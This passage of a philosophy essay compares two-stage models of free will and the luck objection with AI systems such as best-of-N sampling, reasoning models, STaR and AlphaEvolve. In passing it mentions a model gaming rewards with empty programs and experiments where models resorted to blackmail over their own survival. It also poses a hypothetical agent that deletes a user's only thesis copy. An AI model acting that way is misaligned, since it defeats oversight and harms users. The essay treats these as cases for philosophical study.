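One way to test this is to change one part of the process at a time. If every answer in the trainers' key were wrong, the procedure would still keep reasoning that led to the key's answers. Where the model produced no such reasoning, the procedure would still give it the wrong answer and ask for an argument. Now suppose the trainers kept the correct key and changed only the random seed. The model's samples would differ, and it might come to prefer different wording or methods as a result, but it would still be learning to give the correct answers because the trainers' key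 determines which answers it is trained towards.

Children don't choose their first standards either. The small boy in Mele's example, who decides not to snatch his sister's toy, probably learned from his parents that snatching is wrong. But his decision changes him directly, by making him a little more likely to resist next time. A language model that produces a right answer doesn't change unless somebody then trains it on that answer. The trainers also choose the questions and decide when to stop.

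This outside control reduces the effect of early luck. In the earlier example of children who started out alike, both resisting and giving in were habit-forming, so early luck sent about half of them each way. STaR discards failures, which pushes every copy of the model towards right answers. Luck can still affect which methods survive. If two methods pass equally often, one may happen to appear more in an early batch, and later rounds start from that imbalance.

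A model that picked its training samples by its own judgement would come closer to Mele's agent, but it would also be more likely to reinforce its own mistakes. In V1, outside tests were needed to stop a model from earning rewards for empty programs. People who judge their own conduct can make similar mistakes, but other people usually object at some point.

### Whose discovery is it?

Dennett thought a pupil who constructs a geometry proof can claim it as their own, because they try out lines, drop the useless ones and recognise the one that helps. AlphaEvolve also tries out programs, drops most of them and keeps what helps, but its evaluator only measures each program, without understanding what makes it good. Valéry gave most of the credit for an invention to whoever sees the value of what turns up, and in AlphaEvolve the people who decided what to score did much of that work.

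People often contributed more than the scoring function. In FunSearch's work on cap sets, researchers noticed a symmetry in one of the winning programs and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which led to a better result. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, in a two-dimensional grid of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime. Without hints, it found sets only about $q\log q$ points smaller than the whole grid. After they told it that a reduction of about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, it soon found constructions that achieved a fixed fraction of that reduction, and eventually all of it.

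Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's language model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted and that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great.

But someone who had help normally still counts as the author. A mathematician who hears that a construction exists and then finds it still deserves credit for finding it. AlphaEvolve found its 48-multiplication method starting from a simple program. Its four-dimensional Kakeya construction closely resembled one in a published paper that the researchers had not given it, although the language model's training data may have included similar ideas.

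A stronger reason to doubt that Dennett's argument applies is that AlphaEvolve can keep a program even if no part of the system represents why it works, whereas the pupil can say why the extra line helps. The Kakeya result is closer to the pupil's case, because Deep Think supplied a reason and Lean confirmed that it was valid. Dennett might reply that no single part of the pupil's brain understands geometry either. That is a fair argument for crediting the whole arrangement of model, evaluator and proof writer, but not the language model alone. The arrangement also includes the mathematicians who chose the problem and wrote the test.

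## Whether these systems have the two-stage structure

Computer scientists proposed a two-stage account of free will for machines long before anyone paired a language model with a selector. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, divided a decision into two parts. One part works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers. With two possible actions in a situation $s$, the rule is

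$$\text{Choose}(a_1,a_2,s)=\begin{cases}a_1 & \text{if the agent prefers } \text{Result}(a_1,s) \text{ to } \text{Result}(a_2,s),\\ a_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

McCarthy gives the example of greedy John, who prefers whatever makes him richer. If one action would leave him with two million dollars and another with one million, he is certain to choose the two million. But the first part of the process has to treat both actions as possible, because it works out the result of each before the second part selects one. McCarthy thought the human feeling of having options came from our ability to observe the first part in ourselves.

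Under this definition, whether a system has simple free will depends on how it works inside. A tic-tac-toe program that compares the results of its moves has it, but one that plays the same moves from a table does not. Chess programs also have it, but McCarthy suspected that frogs don't, because a frog that sees a fly just flicks out its tongue.

Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, argued that if the chess program fits the two-stage model, the model is too permissive. In Sanchis's three-stage alternative, an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. For example, an agent that has to travel a few kilometres drives in rain, cycles under a grey sky and walks in good weather. After it has chosen, a switch may trip, and the agent then picks at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying where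 it is. If the switch trips on one sunny day in five and the four options are equally likely, the agent still walks on 85% of sunny days.

This excludes ordinary chess programs, but a programmer could easily make one qualify by having it occasionally replace its best move with a random one. The program would play worse, and it is hard to see why it would be any freer. Sanchis also puts chance after the agent has reached a judgement, and Dennett thought it would be insane to want it there. Kane puts chance late too, but his businesswoman has reasons for whichever choice she makes. Sanchis allows that an intuition or a change of mood might trigger the switch, but the choice is then made at random.

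### The systems compared

McCarthy and Sanchis are right that a chess program has two stages, if that means only that it lists options and picks one. The philosophers' models require more. The table compares the agents in their examples (Dennett's Jones, Mele's Nora and Kane's businesswoman) with the AI systems.

| | The philosophers' agents | Best-of-N | Reasoning model | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
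| What chance affects | Considerations (Dennett), marginal beliefs (Mele), the choice itself (Kane) | Finished answers or single actions | Considerations, weighing and answer | Proposed programs |
| Source of randomness | Physical for Mele and Kane, either kind for Dennett | Normally seeded | Normally seeded | Normally seeded |
| What selection responds to | Reasons | Usually a score, sometimes a comparison in words | The reasoning so far, or votes or ratings if there are several answers | Mainly a score from a fixed test |
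| Where the selector is | In the same person | Usually in a separate model | In the same model | In a separate program |
| Who ends deliberation | The person | People, who set N | The model, up to a length limit | People, who set the budget |
| Who revises the standards | The person, in part | People | People, through training | People, between runs |

Seeded randomness is enough for Dennett but not for Mele's modest libertarian or for Kane. It is also the easiest feature to change, because an engineer could connect the system to a source of physical randomness. If the system were an agent, it would then have what Mele calls ultimate control. McCarthy didn't think this kind of freedom mattered much. In an earlier paper on free will in robots, he remarked that East Germany denied its citizens choices but never denied them the free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics (McCarthy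 2000).

Like Dennett's model, best-of-N puts chance first and selection second, and it is even closer to Valéry's remark about invention. It differs from Jones's case in how it selects. McCarthy noted that a typical chess program tries each move in turn, scores it and picks the highest-scoring one, whereas a person compares the consequences of the moves in detail. He thought a program that compared consequences in this way would have more free will, and might match the chess computer Deep Blue with a millionth of the computation.

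A best-of-N system with a reward model works like the typical chess program, in that it gives each answer a score and selects by score alone. The reward model reads the whole answer, so a good argument can raise the score. But a confident tone can raise it too, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which of them did.

A reasoning model is the closest of the three to Jones. Its considerations stay in view and affect the answer, and it can end its own deliberation. But it samples its stopping point, so chance partly determines when it stops, whereas Dennett presented stopping as one of the person's own decisions. Chance can also affect the weighing of considerations and the final answer, where Dennett didn't want it, although the answer is often nearly certain well before the chain of thought ends.

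A reasoning model fits Mele's account less well, because it doesn't confine chance to marginal considerations. Sampling follows the model's probabilities, however relevant the thought is. If a model is 90% likely to make a crucial point in its next token and 10% likely to write something else, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increases the 90% to 99%. If the crucial point starts at 10%, the same change reduces it to about 1%. A low temperature therefore satisfies Mele's account only if the model already gives the considerations that matter a high probability.

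One feature of AlphaEvolve resembles Mele's later view. The programs the system keeps change the odds of its later proposals, though people still decide what counts as success.

None of the three matches Kane's account, which calls for an open choice that helps form the agent's will. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on Kane, treats the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values as the mark of a strong kind of free will, and holds that no current AI system has this ability.

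A system can change its standard by mistake. In the task of merging user data, the agent tested its report against its own wrong labels. But it was still trying to do what the instructions asked, so it failed to follow its goal rather than revising it.

### Whose selection is it?

Suppose Jones describes her two job offers to a friend, and the friend accepts one on her behalf. The friend made the choice, however good the reasons for it. Similarly, in best-of-N, one model often generates the candidates and another selects from them. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made five attempts at a task and a Google model picked one. If anything made a choice there, it was the Google model or the two models together.

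The philosopher Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that free will would belong to an AI system as a whole, not to the computer running it, just as we attribute free will to a person and not to a brain. List also thinks that well-organised groups, such as companies, can be agents in their own right. By analogy, a generator and a selector might together form an agent even if neither was one alone.

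Such a pair would need something to unite its two models. Two models that produce and pick a single answer share little beyond the question. The pairs that Bhandari and colleagues tested worked towards one goal for dozens of turns, and both models read a record of each action the selector had picked. These pairs were more like small organisations, though the selector never saw the reasoning behind the proposals.

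Using one model to generate and select answers doesn't settle how unified the two stages are. In V1, a model rates its own answers in separate calls, much as it would rate anyone else's. Jones's generator and judgement are more closely connected. She can remember why she picked Swarthmore, she has to work there, and the experience affects how she judges later offers. By this standard, a reasoning model that builds on its own earlier steps is more unified than one that rates sixteen of its finished answers.

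### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't choose at all. The paper, from the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers systems based on the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
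2. To make such commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and must be capable of self-attributed action.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Transformer-based systems meet neither requirement, so they don't have this free will.
5. It is therefore a mistake to hold them morally responsible.

The first premise distinguishes a person who deliberately deceives someone from a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver's act expresses a commitment that they can be asked to justify or take back.

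In the second premise, intentionality means being *about* something. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about something only because people interpret it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's meaning intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means regarding what one does as one's own. For example, someone who makes a promise can later recognise that they kept or broke it.

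Under the third premise, free will consists of acting for reasons and owning what one does, and does not require indeterminism. Keshet cites Kane among others in support, but Kane held that free will requires some undetermined choices. A compatibilist could accept the premise more easily than Kane could.

Most of the argument concerns the fourth premise. Keshet says that random sampling makes a model's output vary but doesn't make the model the author of that output. Dennett, Mele and Kane would agree, since none of them thought chance was enough for free will. Keshet applies the same argument to reasoning models that generate several lines of thought and select among them. On Keshet's account, this selection typically relies on likelihood, consistency or an external scoring procedure rather than on recognising and evaluating "reasons as reasons". A model that returns its most frequent answer,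 for example, has not endorsed that answer as its own conclusion.

This is a fair description of majority voting and of most reward models. It fits the selectors in Bhandari's experiment less well, because they explained their picks in words. In the task of merging user data, Kimi K3 rejected a proposal with the correct labels because it expected the script to crash. It chose badly, but an expected crash is a reason not to run a script, and a programmer might have given the same reason.

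A selector's explanation may not show what determined its choice. In the blackmail experiments, removing a model's statements about its own survival made almost no difference to whether it resorted to blackmail. Researchers could test a selector similarly by repairing only the fault named in its explanation and checking whether its choice changes. A change would show that the selector was responding to that fault and not just to something like the proposal's length.

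Keshet could accept such a result and still deny that the selector recognised the fault *as a reason*. But the argument would then depend entirely on whether the selector's states mean anything to the selector itself, and how the system selects would no longer matter.

Keshet leaves open what intrinsic intentionality consists of and allows that it may be physical, so showing that a mechanism produces a model's output can't rule it out. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett makes a similar point about human cells: "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else". Keshet therefore needs a reason to think that a transformer's operations exclude meaning when the operations of neurons do not. The two main reasons Keshet gives are that models learn statistical patterns in language with no grasp of truth, and that models trained on text have no contact with the things the text is about. Keshet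 thinks that adding images or sound has helped only a little.

Both reasons are weaker for some of the systems discussed here. Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true when a model first learns to predict text. But STaR trains a model on its own sampled reasoning when the answer is right, and the joint training in V1 rewards programs that pass tests. An agent working in a terminal also has some contact with things outside its text, because it gets an error message if its script crashes, however plausible the script looked. Describing next-word prediction is therefore not enough to show that a model's states have no meaning for the model, though none of this shows that they do.

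Keshet is more persuasive about commitment. A model's output may support keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and the model has no way to reconcile the two. Models do sometimes detect conflicts within a single chain of thought, as when one identified a mismatch between its answer of 20 binary digits and its later calculation. But normally nothing binds one run to the conclusions of another. Best-of-N depends on this independence because it needs attempts that can differ. Jones, by contrast, is committed to a job once she accepts it, however many options she considered.

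### List's alternative

List also starts from Dennett but reaches a more favourable view of AI. To find out whether a system has free will, List says, we should not ask whether its algorithm is indeterministic. We should ask whether the best explanation of what it does treats it as an agent that chooses. This means checking three conditions:

- *Intentional agency:* it acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires.
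- *Alternative possibilities:* it has different courses of action to choose from.
- *Causal control:* those beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains the third condition with the example of someone who raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The person's intention controls the movement if the arm would not have gone up without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. A description of every neuron would be too detailed to identify what made the difference. The proposed test of Kimi K3's explanation is similar, because it checks whether the selector's choice changes when the reported belief changes.

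The second condition may seem to rule out a computer that follows a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The model that judged résumés in *Thought Branches* gives an example. If $m$ is the computer's complete state, including the seed, and $M$ is a coarser description that includes only the résumé and the model's instructions, then

$$P(\text{interview}\mid m)\in\{0,1\}, \qquad P(\text{interview}\mid M)\approx 0.46.$$

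The 46% used here for a single résumé is the model's average rate. Either decision is possible given only the résumé and the instructions, but the full state of the computer determines which one happens.

A die also has several possible results if we leave out the details of the throw, so having several possible results can't be enough for free will. List needs his other two conditions to exclude the die. Sampling isn't necessary either. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, but he still regards each order as a choice. Likewise, a model that always took its most likely token could have alternatives if the best way to explain its behaviour was to treat it as choosing. On List's view, then, the random first stage is irrelevant to whether a system has free will.

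List thinks chess programs don't have free will, and argues that we can describe one just as well without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to the next. But the rule takes each position to the one that results from the *best* move, as defined by the program's own scoring. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scoring to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice. McCarthy thought chess programs qualify and doubted that apes usually do, whereas List thinks apes probably do.

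The same test suggests different results for different AI systems. In best-of-N with a reward model, "It returns the answer with the highest score" fully explains the selection step. It is much harder to explain, without referring to goals, why K2-Horizon, with Kimi K3 choosing its actions, stopped analysing a program at turn 47 and started to write its own. The natural explanation is that the agent had worked out the method and still needed to produce the file. Tracing the billions of calculations behind that turn would not make the explanation clearer.

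Keshet rejects this kind of argument because treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't show that it has them. That is a good reply to someone who thinks being an agent is nothing more than being predictable in this way. List makes a weaker claim, that a successful explanation is evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. To answer List, Keshet would have to explain why this evidence is misleading for language models.

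### Three different claims

Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* opens by comparing the free will problem to a card trick called "the tuned deck". The magician's colleagues could never explain it because it was really several familiar tricks that shared a name, and he would next use whichever method they had just ruled out. Disputes about AI can similarly treat separate questions as one, because a system may have the two-stage structure without being an agent, and even an agent may lack free will.

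Best-of-N sampling with a reward model has the two-stage structure but shows little sign of agency. A system can also show signs of agency without the structure. Working alone, K2-Horizon had no separate selector, yet it usually succeeded at tasks that required pursuing a goal over many steps. Adding Kimi K3 gave it a clear second stage but not a new goal, so if the pair counts as an agent, K2-Horizon alone probably does too.

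Whether agency amounts to free will depends on the definition of free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes a study in which the philosopher Frank Martela found that two agents based on language models met all three conditions. Martela calls this "functional" free will. List would drop "functional" because he thinks it suggests a lesser kind of free will, but he doesn't claim that any current system qualifies. A libertarian would also require indeterminism, and Keshet would require commitments that mean something to the system itself.

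*The Pragmatist Approach* warns that a definition like List's could let developers escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. But List holds that responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. On his account, a great ape may choose freely without being to blame for what it does, and its keeper may still be responsible for leaving the gate open.

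## Whether two stages answer the luck objection

The two-stage structure might still solve the luck problem for human beings, whatever its value in machines. In the Valerian model, the considerations that have occurred to Jones determine which job she takes, so luck plays no part at the moment she chooses. But nothing about her determined whether she would think of consideration G, and whether she takes the job in Chicago or the one at Swarthmore depends on that.

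### How much depends on luck

Suppose that Jones's generator makes a series of independent draws, that each draw has a 10% chance of producing G, and that G settles the matter for Chicago whenever it arises. After $n$ draws, her chance of choosing Chicago is

$$q = 1-0.9^n,$$

which has the same form as the chance that best-of-N succeeds with a perfect selector. Now imagine two Joneses with exactly the same past up to the start of their deliberation. Each goes to Chicago with probability $q$, so they take different jobs with probability $2q(1-q)$.

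| Draws | Jones chooses Chicago | Jones misses G and chooses Swarthmore | Two identical Joneses take different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 7 | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 44 | 99% | 1% | 2% |

The longer Jones thinks, the lower the risk that she will miss a reason she would have found decisive. The chance that two identical Joneses will choose differently starts low, because a Jones who hardly thinks nearly always misses G. It peaks at about seven draws and then falls. By forty-four draws, she has almost eliminated both kinds of luck, along with the possibility that she will choose Swarthmore.

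Further considerations don't change this pattern. Dennett allows that a consideration H might swing Jones back to Swarthmore. If H also has a 10% chance of arising at each draw, independently of G, she chooses Chicago only when she has thought of G and not of H. The chance of that is 25% after seven draws and 1% after forty-four. Chance affects her decision only because she stops before she has thought of every relevant consideration. As long as these are finite in number and each has some chance of arising, enough searching will almost certainly lead her to the job that all of them together support.

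This creates a dilemma for a libertarian who adopts the model. If chance can change Jones's decision, then which job she takes depends partly on luck in what came to mind. If chance can't change it, she would have made the same decision in a deterministic world, and the libertarian has gained nothing. The number $2q(1-q)$ measures both how open her decision is and how much it depends on luck, so she can't reduce the luck without making the decision less open.

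A libertarian might try to answer the luck objection with cases where chance changes a person's reasons but not her action. Someone who finds a wallet might return it because she thought of the owner's distress, or because she thought of the security cameras. But people would give her more credit for the first reason, so luck still affects how much credit she deserves.

### How Mele and Dennett could reply

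Mele's best reply is to accept that some luck remains and deny that it does any special harm. Jones has no more control over a quantum event that keeps G from her than she would over a deterministic cause, such as her breakfast. If luck of this kind ruled out responsibility, almost no one would be responsible, whichever physical theory is true. Mele's account therefore meets Steward's standard that chance should not leave people with less control than they would have without it.

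This is a good answer to compatibilists, who have to allow such luck themselves. It won't persuade someone who thinks that luck makes responsibility impossible in every world. It also doesn't help with the separate objections that Jones's decision was not up to her and that early chance adds nothing to her control.

Cyr mentions that someone who thinks luck before the choice also threatens freedom could require determination over a longer stretch, perhaps from the start of deliberation to the action. This option makes matters worse for the libertarian, because it removes the luck from Jones's case by removing the undetermined generator. Anyone who moves chance out of the choice to avoid luck therefore has to explain why they shouldn't move it out of deliberation for the same reason.

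Dennett can accept the other half of the dilemma, because he already conceded that indeterminism seems to add nothing to the model. His best reply to the remaining luck is that people who decide to stop deliberating accept responsibility for the result.

A doctor is about to prescribe penicillin to a patient who once mentioned an allergy to it. Suppose each moment of thought has a 10% chance of bringing the allergy to mind. A doctor who writes the prescription after one moment runs a 90% risk of forgetting it, and one who thinks for forty-four moments runs a 1% risk. If the patient has a reaction, we would blame the hasty doctor much more than the careful one. We might even criticise a hasty doctor who happened to remember the allergy at once. People can be responsible for how much they leave to luck, even when they aren't responsible for how the luck turns out.

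But if two equally careful doctors both stop after seven moments, which may be reasonable in a busy clinic, one may remember the allergy while the other forgets it and puts a patient in hospital. Dennett could say that both doctors deserve the same judgement, which seems right, but not that the difference between their prescriptions was either doctor's own doing. The reply also works less well for Jones, who doesn't know there is a G to look for, and it assumes that her decision to stop was not itself a matter of chance.

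Luck also remains in the selector. Jones's values determine how she judges G, and she didn't choose the genes and upbringing that first gave her those values. Philosophers call this constitutive luck, and chance in the generator doesn't reduce it. Cyr notes that if constitutive luck is a problem, it is a problem for every compatibilist view.

### Shabo's objection

Shabo (2018), in *The Two-Stage Luck Objection*, gives a version of the objection that avoids the word "control", because philosophers disagree about what control is. The two stages in the title are steps in Shabo's argument, and the paper isn't about two-stage models of decision. Shabo argues first that the choices libertarians call free are "truly random outcomes", and then that nobody is directly responsible for a truly random outcome. Direct responsibility for a choice is responsibility that doesn't come from being responsible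 for something earlier.

An outcome is truly random in Shabo's sense if it meets four conditions:

- Immediately before it occurred, the state of the world and the laws of nature allowed a different outcome.
- Each possible outcome had an objective probability greater than zero and less than one.
- Neither outcome was anomalous or exceedingly unlikely.
- Beyond those probabilities and whatever accounts for them, nothing further explains which outcome occurred.

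Shabo gives the example of Christine, who can accept a bet for a large sum by activating a machine that will go at random into one of two states. She stands to gain a lot, but accepting would seriously breach her duty to people who have trusted her with their interests. She is torn, with a 55% chance of accepting and a 45% chance of declining, and she accepts. All her beliefs and desires have already contributed to those odds, so nothing else about her can explain why she accepted. Her choice is then truly random, like the machine's state, although she also makes it for reasons.

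This reasoning applies to theories like Kane's, on which events and mental states cause a free choice. Shabo doesn't extend it here to agent-causal theories, which hold that the agent makes a causal contribution beyond that of any events or mental states. The reasoning also doesn't cover theories like Widerker and Schnall's, on which earlier events don't cause free decisions at all.

Why should a truly random choice not be Christine's responsibility? Shabo's answer is the No Guidance Argument, which has six premises:

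1. Christine is responsible for her choice only if she is responsible for choosing as she does, which means for choosing specifically to accept.
2. She is responsible for that only if moral expectations apply to which choice she makes.
3. They apply only if other people can reasonably hold her to them, for instance by blaming her when she violates them.
4. People can reasonably hold her to the expectation that she decline only if they can reasonably expect her to guide her choice by it. She would do so by declining at least partly because she believes she should.
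5. While she is torn, they can reasonably expect this only if that belief could influence which choice follows.
6. The belief can't influence which choice follows, because it has already had all its influence in setting the odds.

It follows that Christine isn't directly responsible for accepting the bet.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth and fifth premises. Shabo supports the fourth by describing someone who wants nothing more than to do what morality requires. She has only moral considerations to "steer by". If we can't reasonably expect her to steer by them, it is unfair to blame her for where she ends up. Shabo thinks the same is true of people with weaker moral motives.

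In support of the fifth, Shabo distinguishes between a belief that is among the causes of a choice and a belief that influences which choice occurs. If Christine had declined, her belief that the bet was wrong would have been among the causes. But it would have counted as a cause only because she declined, and it gave her no way to make sure that she did. Shabo considers the reply that the belief could have influenced her earlier, before she reached her torn state, but answers that she is *directly* to blame for the resulting choice only if she could have guided it while she was torn.

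The fifth premise has a weakness. Suppose Christine's belief made it 99.9% likely that she would decline, and she accepted anyway. Shabo's third condition excludes this case, because accepting was exceedingly unlikely. Yet Shabo's reasons for the fifth premise seem to apply here too, since the belief still affected only the odds. It would be strange to say that nobody could reasonably expect her to decline for moral reasons when she was almost certain to do so.

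Cyr offers a related example in which an assassin fires at a target and hits, despite a 20% chance that a gust of wind would make her miss. Nobody would say that the wind took away her freedom in killing the target. Cyr thinks she would also keep her freedom if her judgement made her decision to shoot highly likely but not certain. If setting very favourable odds is a way of guiding a choice, Christine's belief guided her weakly when it gave her a 45% chance of declining.

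On this view, guidance comes in degrees, and a person's beliefs guide a choice less as the odds get closer to even. Cyr acknowledges that a sceptic may see no difference between 99% probability and certainty, but still doubt that a person settles what they do when the probability is 50% or 75%. This more limited doubt is still a serious problem for Kane, because his theory places freedom in choices where people are torn.

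### Three places for the chance

An undetermined generator produces truly random outcomes. Whether G has occurred to Jones after seven draws meets all four of Shabo's conditions for true randomness, but nobody holds her directly responsible for G occurring to her. Her choice of job is not truly random. Once G is in her mind and her reasoning has determined her choice, the state of the world allows only Chicago, and her beliefs could and did influence which job she took. The two-stage model therefore escapes Shabo's objection as it stands.

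The difficulty can return when a relevant thought doesn't come to mind. Suppose G is a promise that Jones made to a colleague in Chicago, and she breaks it because it never crosses her mind. Shabo says that a moral expectation can still apply to someone who overlooks it, but not to someone who blamelessly lacks the information needed to meet it. If Jones stopped after one draw, some blame seems fair, because she could easily have made the memory more likely by thinking for longer. If she stopped after forty-four and still hadn't remembered the promise, it is hard to say what else she should have done. Mele's ideal deliberator would never be in this position, because directly relevant beliefs are certain to come to mind.

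A fixed selector, such as the reward model in best-of-N, also avoids the objection, because only one candidate can win once the candidates are given. But so does a thermostat. According to Shabo, responsibility requires a belief about what one ought to do, which a system can lack even if its choices aren't random. A score of 8.2 for one answer isn't obviously such a belief.

A randomised selector is closer to Christine. The earlier example gave a score of 2 to helping a victim and 1 to going to a meeting, which made the chance of helping 73%. The selector could draw a number between 0 and 1 from a physical random source and choose to help if the number is below 0.73. If we count the draw as part of the choice, the choice meets all four of Shabo's conditions.

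The moral reason still affects the choice on some draws. Without it, both options might score 1, and the cut-off would be 0.5. A draw of 0.6 would then send the system to the meeting, whereas with the reason the same draw leads it to help. The reason changes the outcome in 23% of draws, which supports the idea that setting the odds is a limited form of guidance. On a draw of 0.9, however, the system abandons the victim with or without the reason.

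An engineer could object that only the draw is truly random, because it comes slightly before the choice, and once the number 0.9 exists the selector is certain to pick the meeting. Mele's warning about the 200 milliseconds applies here, because moving the luck slightly earlier doesn't remove it. A pseudorandom draw doesn't help either. A seed of 41 would explain why the number came out as it did, which nothing does for a truly random draw, but it wouldn't be a reason to leave someone lying in an alley.

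Even if timing alone doesn't matter, putting chance in Jones's generator helps because Jones can examine what chance produces. He can consider G and give it no weight, as Nora can with her memory. The number 0.9 isn't evaluated in this way, and it tips the balance between reasons that the system has already weighed. The advantage of the two-stage model over chance in the choice is that the person judges anything chance contributes before it can affect the decision.

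### Undetermined actions done for reasons

Some libertarians see no need for this safeguard. According to Shabo, Mark Balaguer and Christopher Franklin hold that an exercise of free will is just a truly random choice that someone makes for their own reasons. On this view, Christine differs from the machine because she acted for reasons, while the machine's state is not an action. If she had declined, she would have had reasons for that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Franklin with developing the reply that Steward tested on the plague case, which is that the winning reasons explain a choice because they made it more probable.

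Shabo thinks this doesn't answer the complaint Christine could make if we blamed her. She could ask how, while she was torn, she was supposed to make the right reasons win. Shabo is right that it doesn't help to tell her she would have acted for reasons either way, because we could say the same whichever choice she made, and only one choice was wrong. Balaguer and Franklin could add that her concern for her duty gave her a 45% chance of declining, and that stronger concern would have given her a better chance. This partly answers her, but whether it is enough depends on whether setting the odds of a choice counts as guiding it.

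Shabo also observes that compatibilists already have everything the reply relies on. Christine's reasons, her action and the causal link between them could all exist in a deterministic world. Balaguer and Franklin add only that the link leaves another choice open.

Their reply competes with the two-stage model. If they are right, chance at the moment of choice does no harm, and libertarians don't need to move it into the generator. If Shabo is right, libertarians have a good reason to move it, but then they face the dilemma about what comes to Jones's mind.

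### Replacing the seed with a physical source

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a user's computer. At each step of its reasoning, it has a 10% chance of thinking to check for a backup before it deletes anything. It reasons for seven steps without thinking to check, then deletes the only copy of the user's thesis. Its random draws came from a seeded generator. An engineer then replaces that generator with a device that measures radioactive decay.

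If both sources are good, the agent will behave the same way on average and will still fail to check in 48% of such tasks. The practical difference is that nobody can now reproduce a run from its seed, although the engineer could record the draws and replay them. Dennett doubted that neuroscience could ever show which kind of generator people have. With a computer, the engineer can easily find out by looking inside, even though the difference hardly shows in the agent's behaviour.

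A compatibilist would say that the new device changes nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility. Cyr describes the philosopher John Martin Fischer's argument that our view of ourselves as responsible should not "hang by a thread". If physicists announced that the laws of nature make events certain rather than 99.9% likely, we wouldn't stop holding each other responsible. By the same reasoning, adding the device shouldn't make an AI system responsible if it wasn't already. In the case of the thesis, the same remedies would also be useful with either source. Developers could make the thought of a backup more likely, or have the agent reason for longer before it deletes anything.

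Compatibilists could still disagree about whether the selector should contain a physical source of randomness. A compatibilist who followed Hobart, as Cyr reads him, would accept one in the generator but not in the final selection. Cyr would allow some chance in the final selection too, but wouldn't think it made the system any freer.

For a libertarian, the device removes one obstacle. With a seeded generator, the computer's initial state and input were together enough to produce the deletion, so it could not have been a free choice. A physical source can remove that guarantee, depending on where it is and when it operates. If a decay detector outside the system supplies one seed before the run starts, that seed, the prompt and how people built the system are together sufficient for the decision. The system then lacks Mele's ultimate control, even though the seed was truly random. If the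 detector is part of the system and supplies new draws as it reasons, those outside conditions are no longer sufficient.

A modest libertarian could say that the system has ultimate control over what it does if it is an agent and had the required kind of control over its behaviour before the change. If it isn't an agent, the device makes it unpredictable, like a Geiger counter, but no freer. Kane, Balaguer and Franklin would want physical chance in the selection itself, and a system with its own reasons on both sides of the choice. If engineers built such a system and it chose badly, it could make the same complaint as Christine.
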